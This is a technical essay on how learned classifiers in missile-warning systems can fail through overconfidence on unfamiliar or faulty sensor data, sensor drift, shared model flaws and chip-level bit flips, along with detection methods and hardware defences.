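The classifier's percentages always add up to 100. If a broken detector sends pure noise, the classifier still divides the 100% between "missile" and "reflection", because those are the only classes available. The stated confidence compares the classes with one another and does not measure how closely the input resembles anything in the training data.

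Engineers often check whether a classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels. This check is useful, but it averages over the test data. If 10 of 10,000 test inputs come from a faulty sensor and the classifier gets all 10 wrong with 99.9% confidence, its overall accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point and the calibration results hardly change.

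Calibration also depends on the base rate. Because real launches are rare, developers may train and test a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and harmless objects. A confidence of 99% then means odds of 99 to 1 if half of all detections are missiles. If the true share is 1 in 10,000, the odds become 99 × (1 ÷ 9,999), and the probability that the object is a missile is about 1%. An officer who read the 99% on an alert as the chance of a real launch would overestimate it about a hundredfold, even when every sensor is working.

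### More confidence, further from the training data

Many networks use *ReLU*, which sets each negative intermediate result to zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that classifiers using ReLU almost always become highly confident when the input is very unlike the training examples.

The reason is geometric. ReLU divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the whole network reduces to one simple formula:

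score = weights × input + constant

As the input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the constants matter little, and the gap between the top two scores grows in proportion to the input. The confidence therefore approaches 100%, except in special cases, such as when two classes have exactly the same weights in that region.

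Take the infrared detection with a score gap of 1. Suppose its readings normally lie around a tenth of the way up the sensor's scale, and a failed amplifier drives them all to the top. If the constants cancel out, the gap grows tenfold:

| Readings multiplied by | Score gap | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% |

An amplifier failure has turned a doubtful missile detection into a near-certain one, although nothing outside the sensor has changed. The fault increases the classifier's confidence in whichever class was slightly ahead, so if that had been "reflection", the classifier would have dismissed a real launch with the same 99.995% confidence.

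*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that real inputs have an upper limit, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 100%. A 12-bit brightness sensor, for example, can't report more than 4,095. This limit gives some protection against the extreme case, but very little here, since a tenfold increase was enough.

A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a fixed number. Dividing by 2 would bring the saturated case down to 99.3%, which is still far too high, and lower the confidence for the normal reading to 62%. Rescaling the input works better against this fault. If the software divides each image by its brightest value, a uniform tenfold error cancels out. But then one pixel stuck at 4,000 will reduce the scaled brightness of a missile that reads 400 to a tenth of its normal value.

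When a dead sensor reports zero for every reading, the weights contribute nothing and the scores depend only on the classifier's constants. The classifier then gives the same label with the same confidence in every frame, whatever is happening in the sky. If that label is "no missile", the display looks the same as it would on a night with no missiles.

Better training can reduce overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on inputs far from the normal data, including the worst cases an automatic search could find near those inputs. They report that this worked surprisingly well on images without reducing accuracy on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class for unfamiliar input and proves that this class's score eventually dominates the others as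 the input is scaled up.

For example, if this extra class scores 0.5 on the normal reading and its score grows with the square of the input, it starts with about 6% of the confidence. When the readings increase tenfold, the missile and reflection scores rise to 30 and 20, but the extra class's score rises to 50, which gives it almost all of the confidence. The proof doesn't cover the dead sensor, whose readings have shrunk to zero.

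### Learning the quirks of one instrument

A classifier uses whatever separates the classes in its training data, including features unrelated to missiles. For example, an older satellite might have made 900 of 1,000 launch recordings but only 100 of 1,000 recordings of harmless objects. If its detector left a faint stripe across each image, a classifier that looked only for the stripe would be right 90% of the time.

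Testing on a random sample of the same recordings would not expose the classifier's reliance on the stripe, because the stripe would predict the label there too. In service, the stripe would make every harmless object in the old satellite's images look somewhat like a missile to the classifier. A newer satellite could begin producing false alarms if a fault gave its images a similar stripe.

Missile warning classifiers are especially vulnerable to faulty sensor data because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers have to train them on test launches or simulations. Simulated images may be cleaner than real ones. The classifier could then learn that a clean image means a missile, and a processing fault that smoothed out the noise would make ordinary scenes look like launches. Developers usually guard against this by leaving all the data from one satellite out of training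 and testing only on that data. This works only if they have launch data from several satellites.

### Drift too slow to notice

An ageing sensor's readings drift gradually, without one strange reading that someone might question. Suppose a classifier's score gap in favour of "missile" is (brightness − 100) ÷ 10. A typical reflection has a brightness of 90, which gives a 27% confidence in "missile". If an electronic fault raises the sensor's output by 1% a month, the same reflection reads 101 after a year and 114 after two, and the confidence rises to 54% and then to 81%.

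Falling sensitivity has the opposite effect. For a real missile with a brightness of 120, the classifier would initially output an 88% chance of a missile. After two years of losing 1% of its sensitivity a month, the sensor would report a brightness of 94, and the classifier's output would fall to 36%.

When a sensor drifts slowly, no single month's change stands out from normal variation. Software that compares each reading with those of the past few weeks may never raise a warning, because those earlier readings have drifted too. Operators need a fixed reference, such as a calibration lamp or a star of known brightness, and the sensor's readings from when it was new. Retraining on recent data can make the problem worse if the training set includes faulty readings as examples of normal behaviour.

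### The same false alarm on every unit

The chip that failed in 1980 was in one minicomputer, and NORAD could switch to a backup with different hardware and software. But engineers copy the same learned classifier to every radar or satellite that uses it, so if one copy mistakes a certain kind of cloud for a missile, the others will too.

Suppose an error in a model causes a false alarm once in a million hours of operation. On one satellite that is about once in 114 years, so even long testing would probably miss it. If all 154 satellites in the planned American network ran that model, one of them would raise a false alarm about every nine months. A solar storm or a bad software update could also cause false alarms on many satellites on the same day, as with other common-cause failures.

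Running three copies of a model and taking a majority vote can catch a calculation error in one processor, but not a flaw in the model, because all three working copies make the same mistake on the same input. Adding a second model with a different design helps somewhat, but if both were trained on the same recordings, they may have learned to rely on the same artefact, such as a stripe. A more cautious operator would install a new model on a few units first and keep the old one running alongside it, so that disagreements show up before the whole network switches.

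### Three ways to detect unfamiliar input

*Out-of-distribution detection* methods flag an input as unlike the data a classifier was trained on. Most compute a score for each input and flag the input when its score crosses a threshold. The methods differ in what they measure, and each misses different kinds of sensor fault.

*Score-based* methods use the classifier's own output. The simplest flags any input whose top confidence is low, so it would accept the saturated reading, which has a confidence of 99.995%. A more refined one, the energy method, adds up e^(score) over all classes and takes the logarithm. A high result means the input is treated as familiar. The result is 3.3 for scores of 3 and 2, and 30 for the saturated scores of 30 and 20, so this method would also rate the faulty reading as more familiar than the good one. Some versions cap unusually large values inside the network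 to prevent this. Score-based methods need little computation and no second network, but they depend on the scores that the fault has distorted.

*Distance-based* methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples. Suppose that missiles in the training data have an average brightness of 100 in one infrared band and 60 in another, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. If the two vary independently, the distance is:

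distance = √[((band 1 − 100) ÷ 10)² + ((band 2 − 60) ÷ 5)²]

A reading of 110 and 60 is at a distance of 1, while the saturated reading of 1,000 and 600 is at 141 and a dead sensor's zeros are at 16, so both faults are obvious by this measure. Real systems usually compute the distance from features inside the network because raw images contain too many numbers, but the network may already have discarded the detail that would reveal the fault. *Doppler RaDAR Single-Frame Anomaly Detection and Consistency Assessment* (2026) describes a related statistical method for radars that measure speed, which uses a Gaussian model of the signal's spectrum that depends on velocity. The method works on a single frame, which avoids the delay of waiting for more.

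*Reconstruction-based* methods train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress normal data and rebuild it. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt version suggests unfamiliar input. In the two-band example, the second reading is normally 0.6 times the first, so a simple autoencoder could keep only the first number and rebuild the second from it. If the second band fails and the sensor reads 100 and 0, the autoencoder rebuilds 100 and 60, and the error of 60 exposes the fault. But it rebuilds both the saturated 1,000 and 600 and a blank 0 and 0 perfectly, so it misses both faults. Larger autoencoders can have the same weakness, since a blank image is easier to rebuild than a complex real one.

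Combining methods makes sense because they miss different faults. Even a simple rule that rejects readings at the top of the scale would catch the saturated sensor, and engineers should use such rules before more complex methods.

### Tests on damaged radar data

Research on unfamiliar input often presents new objects to a working sensor. *FARE* (2025), for example, combines out-of-distribution detection with face recognition by radar, so the unfamiliar input may be a stranger's face recorded by a working radar. Recent work on car radars is more relevant to hardware faults because researchers can deliberately damage the equipment or the data.

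*Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) tests the effect of missing receiver channels. A radar finds an object's direction by comparing its echo across several receivers, so losing some of them makes it harder to separate two nearby objects. The test starts with a signal at 80 metres that is close to the training conditions, then removes channels step by step and adds noise. This gradual approach is sensible because slight damage is harder to detect than total failure.

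It compares two ways of estimating uncertainty. One uses the von Mises distribution, a bell curve for angles, which assigns probability only to possible directions. The other can also assign probability to values outside that range. Both methods detected the damaged input about equally well, even though the von Mises distribution describes angles better.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides software that adds faults to good recordings. Its radar examples include three hardware faults, three calibration faults, eleven environmental effects, and combinations such as a warped antenna with stray reflections. For each example, it gives the share of radar cells that change. This share measures damage to the data but is a poor guide to the effect on classification, since one altered cell on a target may matter more than thousands in empty air. The examples apply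 severe faults to a single frame, so they illustrate the tool and don't provide failure rates.

*Rad-R* (2026) uses physical faults. In one set-up, a motor with an unbalanced weight is bolted to the radar's bracket and shakes it at 40 cycles a second while another instrument records the movement. The data set contains the radar's unprocessed signal, so researchers can see how a fault changes each later stage of processing. It is mainly meant for training models that diagnose the fault, but it could also be used to test whether an out-of-distribution detector flags the faulty data.

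Researchers usually summarise such detectors with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a higher abnormality score than a randomly chosen normal one. A coin toss would give 50%. A high figure can hide poor performance at the low false-alarm rates that a warning system needs. If the scores of normal and faulty inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC translates into detection rates as follows:

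| AUROC | Faults detected with 1% false flags | Faults detected with 0.1% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 22% |
| 99% | 83% | 58% |

A satellite that takes a frame every ten seconds produces 8,640 a day. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 86 false flags a day, and at an AUROC of 95% it would still miss half of the faulty frames. Lowering the rate to 0.1% cuts the false flags to about nine a day, but the detector would then miss 78% of the faulty frames. The detector has many chances to catch a lasting fault, but they aren't independent, because a fault that looks normal in one frame will probably look normal in the next.

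These rates are calculated examples. The car-radar work doesn't establish the rates for a warning satellite, which observes different scenes and has different faults.

### When the unfamiliar object is a new weapon

A new type of missile is also unlike the training data. Collins told Congress to expect "diverse unanticipated missile threats", and said defenders must assume any missile can manoeuvre in every phase of flight. A filter that discards unfamiliar input to suppress false alarms could therefore discard the first real warning of a new weapon. An attacker might design a missile to look unfamiliar enough for the filter to reject it.

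Some radar engineers treat an unfamiliar echo as a possible target, whereas a filter against faults would reject it. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) trains a network on echoes that contain no targets, and treats anything that doesn't fit this background as a possible target. The method is meant to address a weakness of traditional detectors, which assume a certain statistical pattern in the echoes from waves or terrain. When the real echoes depart from that pattern, engineers lose control of the false-alarm rate. The abnormality score alone can't show whether an echo should be detected or rejected, because a new missile and a broken receiver can both produce data far from the training data.

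The best answer to the objection is to send unfamiliar input to a human officer and never discard it automatically. The display should show "unfamiliar" as a separate result, alongside the raw readings, the sensor health data and the readings from other sensors, so that the officer can look for a voltage drop or a matching radar track. Treating "unfamiliar" as a mild form of "hostile", the way Patriot's profile treated a missing IFF reply, would be dangerous.

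People can sometimes outperform automated systems at missile warning. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission* reports that one American operator beat an automated system at a key task every time and made missile reports faster and more accurate. The article is a military news item praising her, and it doesn't give the number of trials or identify the automated system as a learned one. It is still a reason to doubt that the software should make the final decision on unusual cases.

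At 86 false flags a day for each satellite, a human checker would have to examine one about every 17 minutes, and might stop looking carefully after months of harmless flags. Requiring a strange signal to persist for several frames would reduce the number of false flags, but there is little time to confirm a submarine-launched missile.

GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of US Strategic Command, has said AI will not replace humans for key decisions. That promise offers little protection if a filter has already deleted the data showing a launch, because no human would know there was anything to decide. The software that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in September 2026 raises the same problem if it runs in a fully automated mode. No analyst would be there to review unfamiliar cases, so the buyers will have to decide in advance whether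 the system holds them, raises an alarm or lets them go.

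## Chip errors inside a learned classifier

A fault in the memory that stores a learned classifier's weights, or in the processor that multiplies them, can make the classifier mislabel a detection even when the sensor works perfectly. Software that checks the image for signs of a broken sensor will find nothing wrong. As with the NORAD minicomputer of 1980, the error enters after the sensor has taken its reading, so an officer who can see the raw image may be able to catch it.

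### How one wrong bit changes a number

A *bit flip* is a change in the value of a stored or computed binary digit, caused by radiation, wear or a defect. On the ground, the radiation is mostly neutrons that cosmic rays knock loose in the atmosphere. Satellites have no atmosphere to shield them, so protons and heavier particles strike their chips directly, as they do infrared detectors. This exposure matters more as satellites process more data on board instead of sending every raw image to the ground.

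How long the error lasts depends on where it occurs. A bit flip during a calculation spoils one result, while a flip in a stored weight can affect every image until the software reloads the weights. A defect that holds a bit at 0 or 1 may last as long as the chip.

Many classifiers use 32-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

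The number 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 126, which is 01111110 in binary. If the first digit of the exponent flips, the exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last digit of the fraction adds only 0.00000006.

| Original number | Bit that flips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 0.5 | Sign bit | −0.5 |
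| 0.5 | Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 1.0 | Highest exponent bit | Infinity |
| 3.0 | Highest exponent bit | 0.000…, with the first other digit in the 39th decimal place |

The same bit flip can therefore be disastrous or nearly harmless, depending on the number it changes. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of 65,536 flips at each of two exponent bits in one layer of a small image classifier. Accuracy fell sharply when the original value lay in some ranges and hardly changed when it lay in others.

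Suppose a classifier scores a detection 2 for "missile" and 3 for "reflection", which gives "missile" a confidence of 27%. One of the network's intermediate values is 0.5, with a weight of 0.2 for "missile" and −0.1 for "reflection". If the value's highest exponent bit flips, the missile score jumps to about 3.4 × 10^37, the reflection score becomes hugely negative, and the classifier reports a missile with 100% confidence. If the signs of the two weights were reversed, the same flip would make it report a reflection with 100% confidence, even if the object were a real missile.

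### How often a flip changes the label

Researchers study such errors by *fault injection*, inserting errors on purpose and comparing the output with that of an error-free run. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017), an influential early study, simulated chips running four image classifiers. The researchers inserted 3,000 single-bit faults into each kind of storage element they tested, one per run, and counted how often the top-ranked class changed.

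The number format strongly affected how often a fault changed the label. In AlexNet, one of the four classifiers, 0.38% of faults did so with ordinary 32-bit numbers. The share was 7.19% in a wide 32-bit format, which can store values up to about two million, and about 0.03% in a narrow one, which stops at 32. In these two formats, a single bit flip can change a value by up to about the format's limit. For one high bit in a similar network, the chance of a changed label was 26.65% in the wide format and 0.22% in the narrow one.

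In the ordinary format, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the label. Flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0, because they can produce large numbers in networks where most values lie near zero.

Newer experiments mostly agree. The worst case in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) was again the highest exponent bit flipping from 0 to 1. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) tested a network that looks for anomalies in satellites, which is closer to on-board use, and also found that most of the damage came from faults in the exponent.

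The evidence on the sign bit is less clear. Li and colleagues found sign flips mostly harmless. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) reports that an image generator still worked well when 1% of its numbers had a flip in a low fraction bit, but that flips in the sign and exponent bits ruined the picture. That result groups sign and exponent bits together, so the exponent flips could account for all of the damage.

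*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a later review by Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), collects results from several studies. The chance that a low-level error reached the output ranged from about 0.09% to 1.6%. For the NiN network, it was 1.62% with 32-bit numbers and 0.28% with 16-bit ones. For networks using 8-bit integers, it ranged from 0.15% to 0.8%. Small differences between these figures mean little because the studies inserted errors at different points in the hardware.

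The harm a fault does also depends on which layer it hits, though less predictably. In 2017, Li and colleagues found that faults in the final, fully connected layers were especially harmful because those layers directly rank the classes. Faults in the first two layers of AlexNet did little harm because a later step averaged each wrong value with its neighbours. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020) also found that the last layer was the most critical, but in its networks the first layers were more critical than the other deeper layers. Engineers would therefore have to test the particular network they intend to use.

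A threat classifier with few classes might be more fragile than AlexNet, which has 1,000. ConvNet, the smallest network in the 2017 study, has only ten classes and few layers, and faults changed its labels much more often. With 32-bit numbers, Li and colleagues estimated that faults in the arithmetic circuits would cause 1.76 wrong labels per billion hours in ConvNet, compared with 0.02 in AlexNet. Faults also disturbed ConvNet's confidence scores more easily. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) counts an error as tolerable if it changes the output numbers but not the label. But a warning officer might not be able to tolerate an error that raises the confidence of a missile report from 60% to 99%.

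These percentages apply only once a flip has happened. The 2017 study assumed about 20 flips per megabit of memory every billion hours. A network with 100 million 32-bit weights occupies 3,200 megabits, so at that rate a flip would occur about every 21 months if the memory were unprotected. The rate would be higher in orbit and depend on the orbit, the shielding and the chip.

Tests with real radiation can reveal faults that a simulation leaves out. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes tests of a chip that classifies handwritten digits in a neutron beam. The chip's accuracy stayed near 82% in runs of about 20 minutes, but fell abruptly in two of six runs lasting about four hours. The accompanying simulations included only bit flips in the stored weights, and the drops may have had another cause. Six runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

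### Silent errors in large computer fleets

Some chips leave the factory with small defects, and others develop them as they age. These defects can cause *silent data corruption*, in which a processor produces a wrong result without signalling an error. A Google paper, *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. Facebook saw a similar rate, and in one case there, a single wrong computation made rows of data disappear from an application.

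The company, now called Meta, has since reported a higher rate of silent corruption, at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for flips caused by radiation (Meta, 2025). It doesn't say over what period, so the figures are hard to apply elsewhere. Computer Architecture Today, a research blog, gives manufacturers' target for commercial chips as 100 defective parts per million, so one per thousand is ten times the target. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Google's Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) likewise put the number of defective chips that escape factory tests at ten or more times the industry's targets.

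If one chip in a thousand has such a defect, and each of 154 warning satellites carries one chip, the chance that at least one satellite has a defective chip is about 14%. Satellite chips may undergo stricter tests, but radiation and years without repair make defects more likely.

Training a large AI model exposes many defects because thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) compute together for months. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) classifies 37 unexpected interruptions (5.5% of the total) on about 32,000 GPUs as "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption". The category includes other numerical problems, so silent corruption may have caused fewer than 37. It also leaves out corruption that nobody noticed.

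*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs by the Chinese technology company ByteDance, is the most detailed account of such defects. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. Only a quarter of the defects appeared before the GPUs entered service, while 40% appeared after about a year. Temperature, clock speed and memory-error counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs, so operators would have had no warning of these defects from sensor health data that records a processor's temperature and voltage.

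Some of these GPUs made an error every time the engineers repeated the task that had exposed them, and others about once in 100 million repeats. When the engineers added software to record intermediate results, the error rate of two GPUs fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing. The chip that NORAD blamed in 1980 also did not fail on the test bench. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a study of real defective machines, found that errors occurred unevenly over time and in different patterns on each machine.

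Single-bit flips do not simulate these defects well. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of its logic gates and held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 in each run. Of the corrupted values, 50.68% became zero, 48.31% became ordinary-looking wrong numbers, and only 1.01% became infinity or "not a number" (NaN), the code for an undefined result. Fewer than 40% of the ordinary-looking errors were changes to a single bit.

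Real defects may be milder in one way and worse in another than the faults in experiments that flip every bit equally often. In Tung and colleagues' simulation, the exponent bits, which do the most damage, were the least affected. But a fault in the control circuits often corrupted 20–75% of a GPU processing unit's output at once, whereas most injection experiments change a single number. Tung and colleagues ran short arithmetic programs, not a classifier, so their results don't show how often a classifier's label would change.

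### Defences and what they cost

*Error-correcting memory* stores extra check bits beside the data. A common version adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5% more memory. It corrects any single wrong bit and detects any two, but three or more can go undetected. It also protects only stored data, so if the processor multiplies two numbers wrongly, the memory stores the wrong answer unchanged. ByteDance's GPUs had this protection and still corrupted their results.

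Even a strong error-correcting code fails if there are enough errors. In *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025), accuracy fell to chance at high bit-flip rates. Engineers can reduce the hardware overhead by concentrating protection on the most dangerous bits. In the 2017 study, reinforcing selected storage elements in the arithmetic circuits cut their estimated failure rate to a hundredth while increasing their area by about 20%.

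Harmful errors tend to be large, so limits on a classifier's internal values can catch many of them. In one AlexNet test, 80% of the faulty values that changed the label lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with about 10% of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues' detector records each layer's range during normal operation, adds a 10% margin and flags any value outside the widened range. It caught about 92% of the faults that would have changed the label.

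*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) describes a way to correct faults by forcing out-of-range values back into range. According to Li and colleagues' 2025 review, this made networks 3 to 50 times more resilient with no loss of accuracy and almost no delay. The tests assumed error-correcting memory and usually a single fault per run.

A limit doesn't restore the correct value, though. Suppose the intermediate value in the earlier example never normally exceeds 5, so the limit is 5.5. After the flip, the software reduces 1.7 × 10^38 to 5.5. The missile score is then 3 and the reflection score 2.5, so "missile" is still the more likely class, with 62% confidence. A limit also doesn't correct a value that wrongly becomes zero, and it could weaken the signal from a real missile that is brighter than anything in the recorded data.

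Matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's computation, and a *checksum* can test it with little extra arithmetic. Suppose a layer has two rows of weights, (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the inputs are 5 and 6. The outputs are 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. Adding the rows of weights gives (4, 6), and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56, which equals 17 + 39. If an error turns the 39 into 55, the outputs add up to 72 instead of 56, so the check detects the error.

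For a layer with 1,000 rows of weights, the extra row adds about 0.1% to the multiplications. Meta uses a broader version of this approach, called algorithmic fault tolerance. It reports minimal overhead in training on ordinary processors, but says the method takes engineering work throughout the software.

The checksum has three weaknesses:

- Rounding means that real sums rarely match exactly, so the check has to allow small differences. One of ByteDance's defective GPUs made errors of less than 0.001, which might pass.
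- If a control fault skips the whole operation and leaves zeros in both the outputs and the check, the two will match.
- If a weight changes in memory before the computer adds up the rows, the check will match the wrong weight. Engineers can avoid this by calculating the row of sums in advance and storing it separately.

Running the calculation twice shows whether the results disagree, and a third run allows a majority vote. According to Tung and colleagues, these methods require two and three times the original computation, which is a heavy burden for a satellite with limited power. The copies should run on separate chips, since a chip with a permanent defect may repeat the same error.

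Separate chips of the same design can still share a flaw. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to be missing entries from a table it used for division. Every affected chip gave the same wrong answer to certain divisions, so comparing the outputs of three of them would not have revealed the error.

| Defence | Approximate cost | Would it catch a design flaw in identical chips? |
|---|---|---|
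| Error-correcting memory | 12.5% more memory | No, if the flaw is in the arithmetic |
| Limits on internal values | Almost no extra time | Only if the wrong values leave the normal range |
| Matrix checksum | 0.1% more multiplications for 1,000 rows | Often, unless the flaw makes the check match or lies outside matrix multiplication |
| Two or three identical chips | Two or three times the computation | No, because the chips agree |
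| Two or three different chip designs | The same, plus extra software | Usually |

Different chip designs may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so engineers can't require identical scores. They have to compare the labels instead, or accept scores that are close enough.

### Could a chip error look like an attack?

Most random bit flips don't change the label, and those that occur during a calculation are brief. As an invented example, suppose a classifier in orbit has one such flip a day, and 0.4% of these flips turn a harmless detection into a "missile". The classifier would then produce a false label about every 250 days. If the system also requires the label to persist for three frames, a false alarm would need separate harmful flips in three consecutive frames, which is effectively impossible outside a severe solar storm.

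A lasting fault is more dangerous because it can repeat the same mistake in every frame, as a hot pixel does. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) tested networks that find objects in photographs, including street scenes. In the worst cases, one brief bit flip made a network report more than 100 false objects in an image or miss about 90% of the real ones. When they held a single bit at 1 throughout a video, false objects persisted from frame to frame and covered up to 83% of the image, and the network missed up to 64% of the real objects.

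A driver would recognise a hundred phantom cars as nonsense, but a warning officer might not dismiss a hundred phantom missiles so easily. Petrov doubted his alarm partly because it showed only five. The phantoms would still have to follow believable paths from places where missiles are based, which a random error is unlikely to produce. A fault that relabels real detections is more worrying, because a cloud or a falling rocket body already has a position and perhaps a track, and only its class has to change.

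Chip errors can also hide a real attack. If a defect sets the network's intermediate values to zero, the classifier may give the same label whatever the sensor detects. A computer treats any statement that NaN is greater or smaller than another number as false. If the missile score is NaN, software that raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold would therefore not sound the alarm, while software that discards detections when the score is below the threshold would keep them.

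A bit flip can also stop the classifier from producing any output. In *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,442,840 flips into a simulated neural-network system that selects particle collisions for recording. They checked for stalls, delays and damaged data packets, but not wrong labels. When they monitored only the final output, their estimates of the time between failures differed by up to 78.7% from those they got by monitoring each stage. In a warning system, each stage should therefore send its own heartbeat signal.

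Wrong labels would cause false alarms more often than missed attacks, because nearly everything a warning sensor detects is harmless. If one detection in 10,000 is a missile, and an error is equally likely to change either kind of label, errors will create 9,999 false missiles for every real one they hide. A hidden missile would be much harder to notice, though, because there would be no alarm to investigate.

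None of these experiments used a missile classifier, and the published rates count all changed labels together, without separating false alarms from missed threats. Engineers could measure the risk of false alarms by inserting lasting faults into a real threat classifier, feeding it recorded sensor data, and counting how many false tracks survive the persistence and motion checks. Until someone publishes such a test, there is no sound basis for estimating that risk numerically.

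One precaution is to rerun the classifier on the raw image, using a chip of a different design, whenever it raises a missile alarm. This should take much less time than waiting for radar confirmation, and it needs little extra power because alarms are rare. But it can't catch a missile that the first chip missed, because the second chip runs only after an alarm. Catching those errors requires the second chip to also check some of the frames that raised no alarm.

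## Whether a learned classifier can tell a hardware artefact from a real signal

Rerunning a classifier on a second chip can expose an error in the first chip, but not an artefact that was already in the image. To catch an artefact, the software would have to recognise from the data that the instrument, not a missile, produced the detection. Nobody has published a test of such software on missile warning data. Scientists have built and tested similar software for gravitational-wave detectors, telescopes, a lightning sensor and seismic networks, where they can often check later which detections were real.

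The argument that it can work has four premises:

1. Artefacts differ from real signals.
2. The difference is present in the data that the system records.
3. Engineers have enough labelled examples of both to train a classifier.
4. Future faults will resemble past ones.

All four conditions have to hold. A classifier can't learn a difference that the sensor doesn't record, and what it learns from old faults may be useless for recognising a new one.

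### Noise bursts in gravitational-wave detectors

The best evidence that artefacts look different from real signals comes from astronomy. Gravitational waves are ripples in space, produced, for instance, when two black holes merge. The American LIGO observatories and Virgo in Italy measure them as tiny changes in length. These detectors also record *glitches*, short bursts of noise from the instrument or its surroundings. LIGO recorded about one a minute in the first part of the observing run that began in May 2023.

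Gravity Spy, an early classifier, sorts glitches into 23 predefined classes by their shape in spectrograms, which show how strong a signal is at each frequency over time (*Poissonian Analysis of Glitches Observed in the LIGO Gravitational Wave Interferometers*, 2025). Álvarez-López, Chan and colleagues (2026) present a successor in *GSpyNetTree-O4* that checks possible gravitational waves for glitches. It uses three neural networks, for different total masses of the merging objects.

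| Network | Test samples | Glitches found | Glitch-free samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mass | 11,960 | 97.9% | 2.9% |
| High mass | 13,216 | 97.7% | 3.4% |
| Extremely high mass | 9,891 | 95.4% | 4.0% |

The glitches in this test were real, but the gravitational waves were simulated signals that the researchers had added to quiet recordings.

The classifier also helped with a false alarm on 8 July 2023, when the observatories alerted astronomers to what looked like two merging black holes. The high-mass network assigned a probability of 97.9% to "Blip", a common and very short kind of glitch, and 0.2% to a gravitational wave. The observatories withdrew the candidate about 40 minutes after first identifying it. That delay is acceptable in astronomy, but it is longer than the flight time of a missile from the other side of the world.

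A glitch and a real signal can also arrive together. More than 30% of the candidates in a recent catalogue occurred close to a glitch. The classifier's first version could assign only one class, and it labelled more than 60% of the signals near a glitch as glitches only. The new version scores each class separately, so it can report both. It is still less reliable when the glitch is loud or covers the same frequencies as the signal. When simulated low-mass signals overlapped with a type of glitch called "Scratchy", it identified both in only 56.9% of samples and reported the glitch alone in 41.2%.

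A missile-warning sensor with a fault can still detect a real missile. A classifier that has to choose between "fault" and "missile" may correctly identify the fault and dismiss the launch. It should test for artefacts and missiles separately.

### When a fault and an attack produce the same data

Even if most artefacts look different from real signals, some faults may produce exactly the data that an attack would. If an attack and a fault are equally likely to produce the data, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so if the odds of an attack were 1 to 1,000 before the data arrived, they are still 1 to 1,000 afterwards. A larger network or more training can't change this, because the input is the same. If a classifier still reports "missile" with 99% confidence, that confidence reflects its training rather than evidence in the data.

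Thomas DiNanno, an American official, claimed that a secret nuclear test took place at Lop Nor, China, on 22 June 2020. The organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty reported no seismic event consistent with a nuclear explosion that day. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) sets out three possibilities, which are that the explosion was too weak for the network to detect, that the data centre missed it, or that there was no explosion. The lack of a reported event makes a large explosion unlikely, but it doesn't show which of the three is correct. Searching the original recordings again with a more sensitive method can show whether the data centre missed something, but it can't rule out a test in an underground cavity that muffled the signal too much for that method to detect.

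Sensor health data can help distinguish a fault from an attack when the image alone cannot. Suppose a voltage drop accompanies 90% of faults of a certain kind, but happens by chance during only 1% of launches. If the operators find a drop, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of 90, from 1:1,000 to 1:90,000. If they find none, the odds rise about tenfold, to roughly 1:100.

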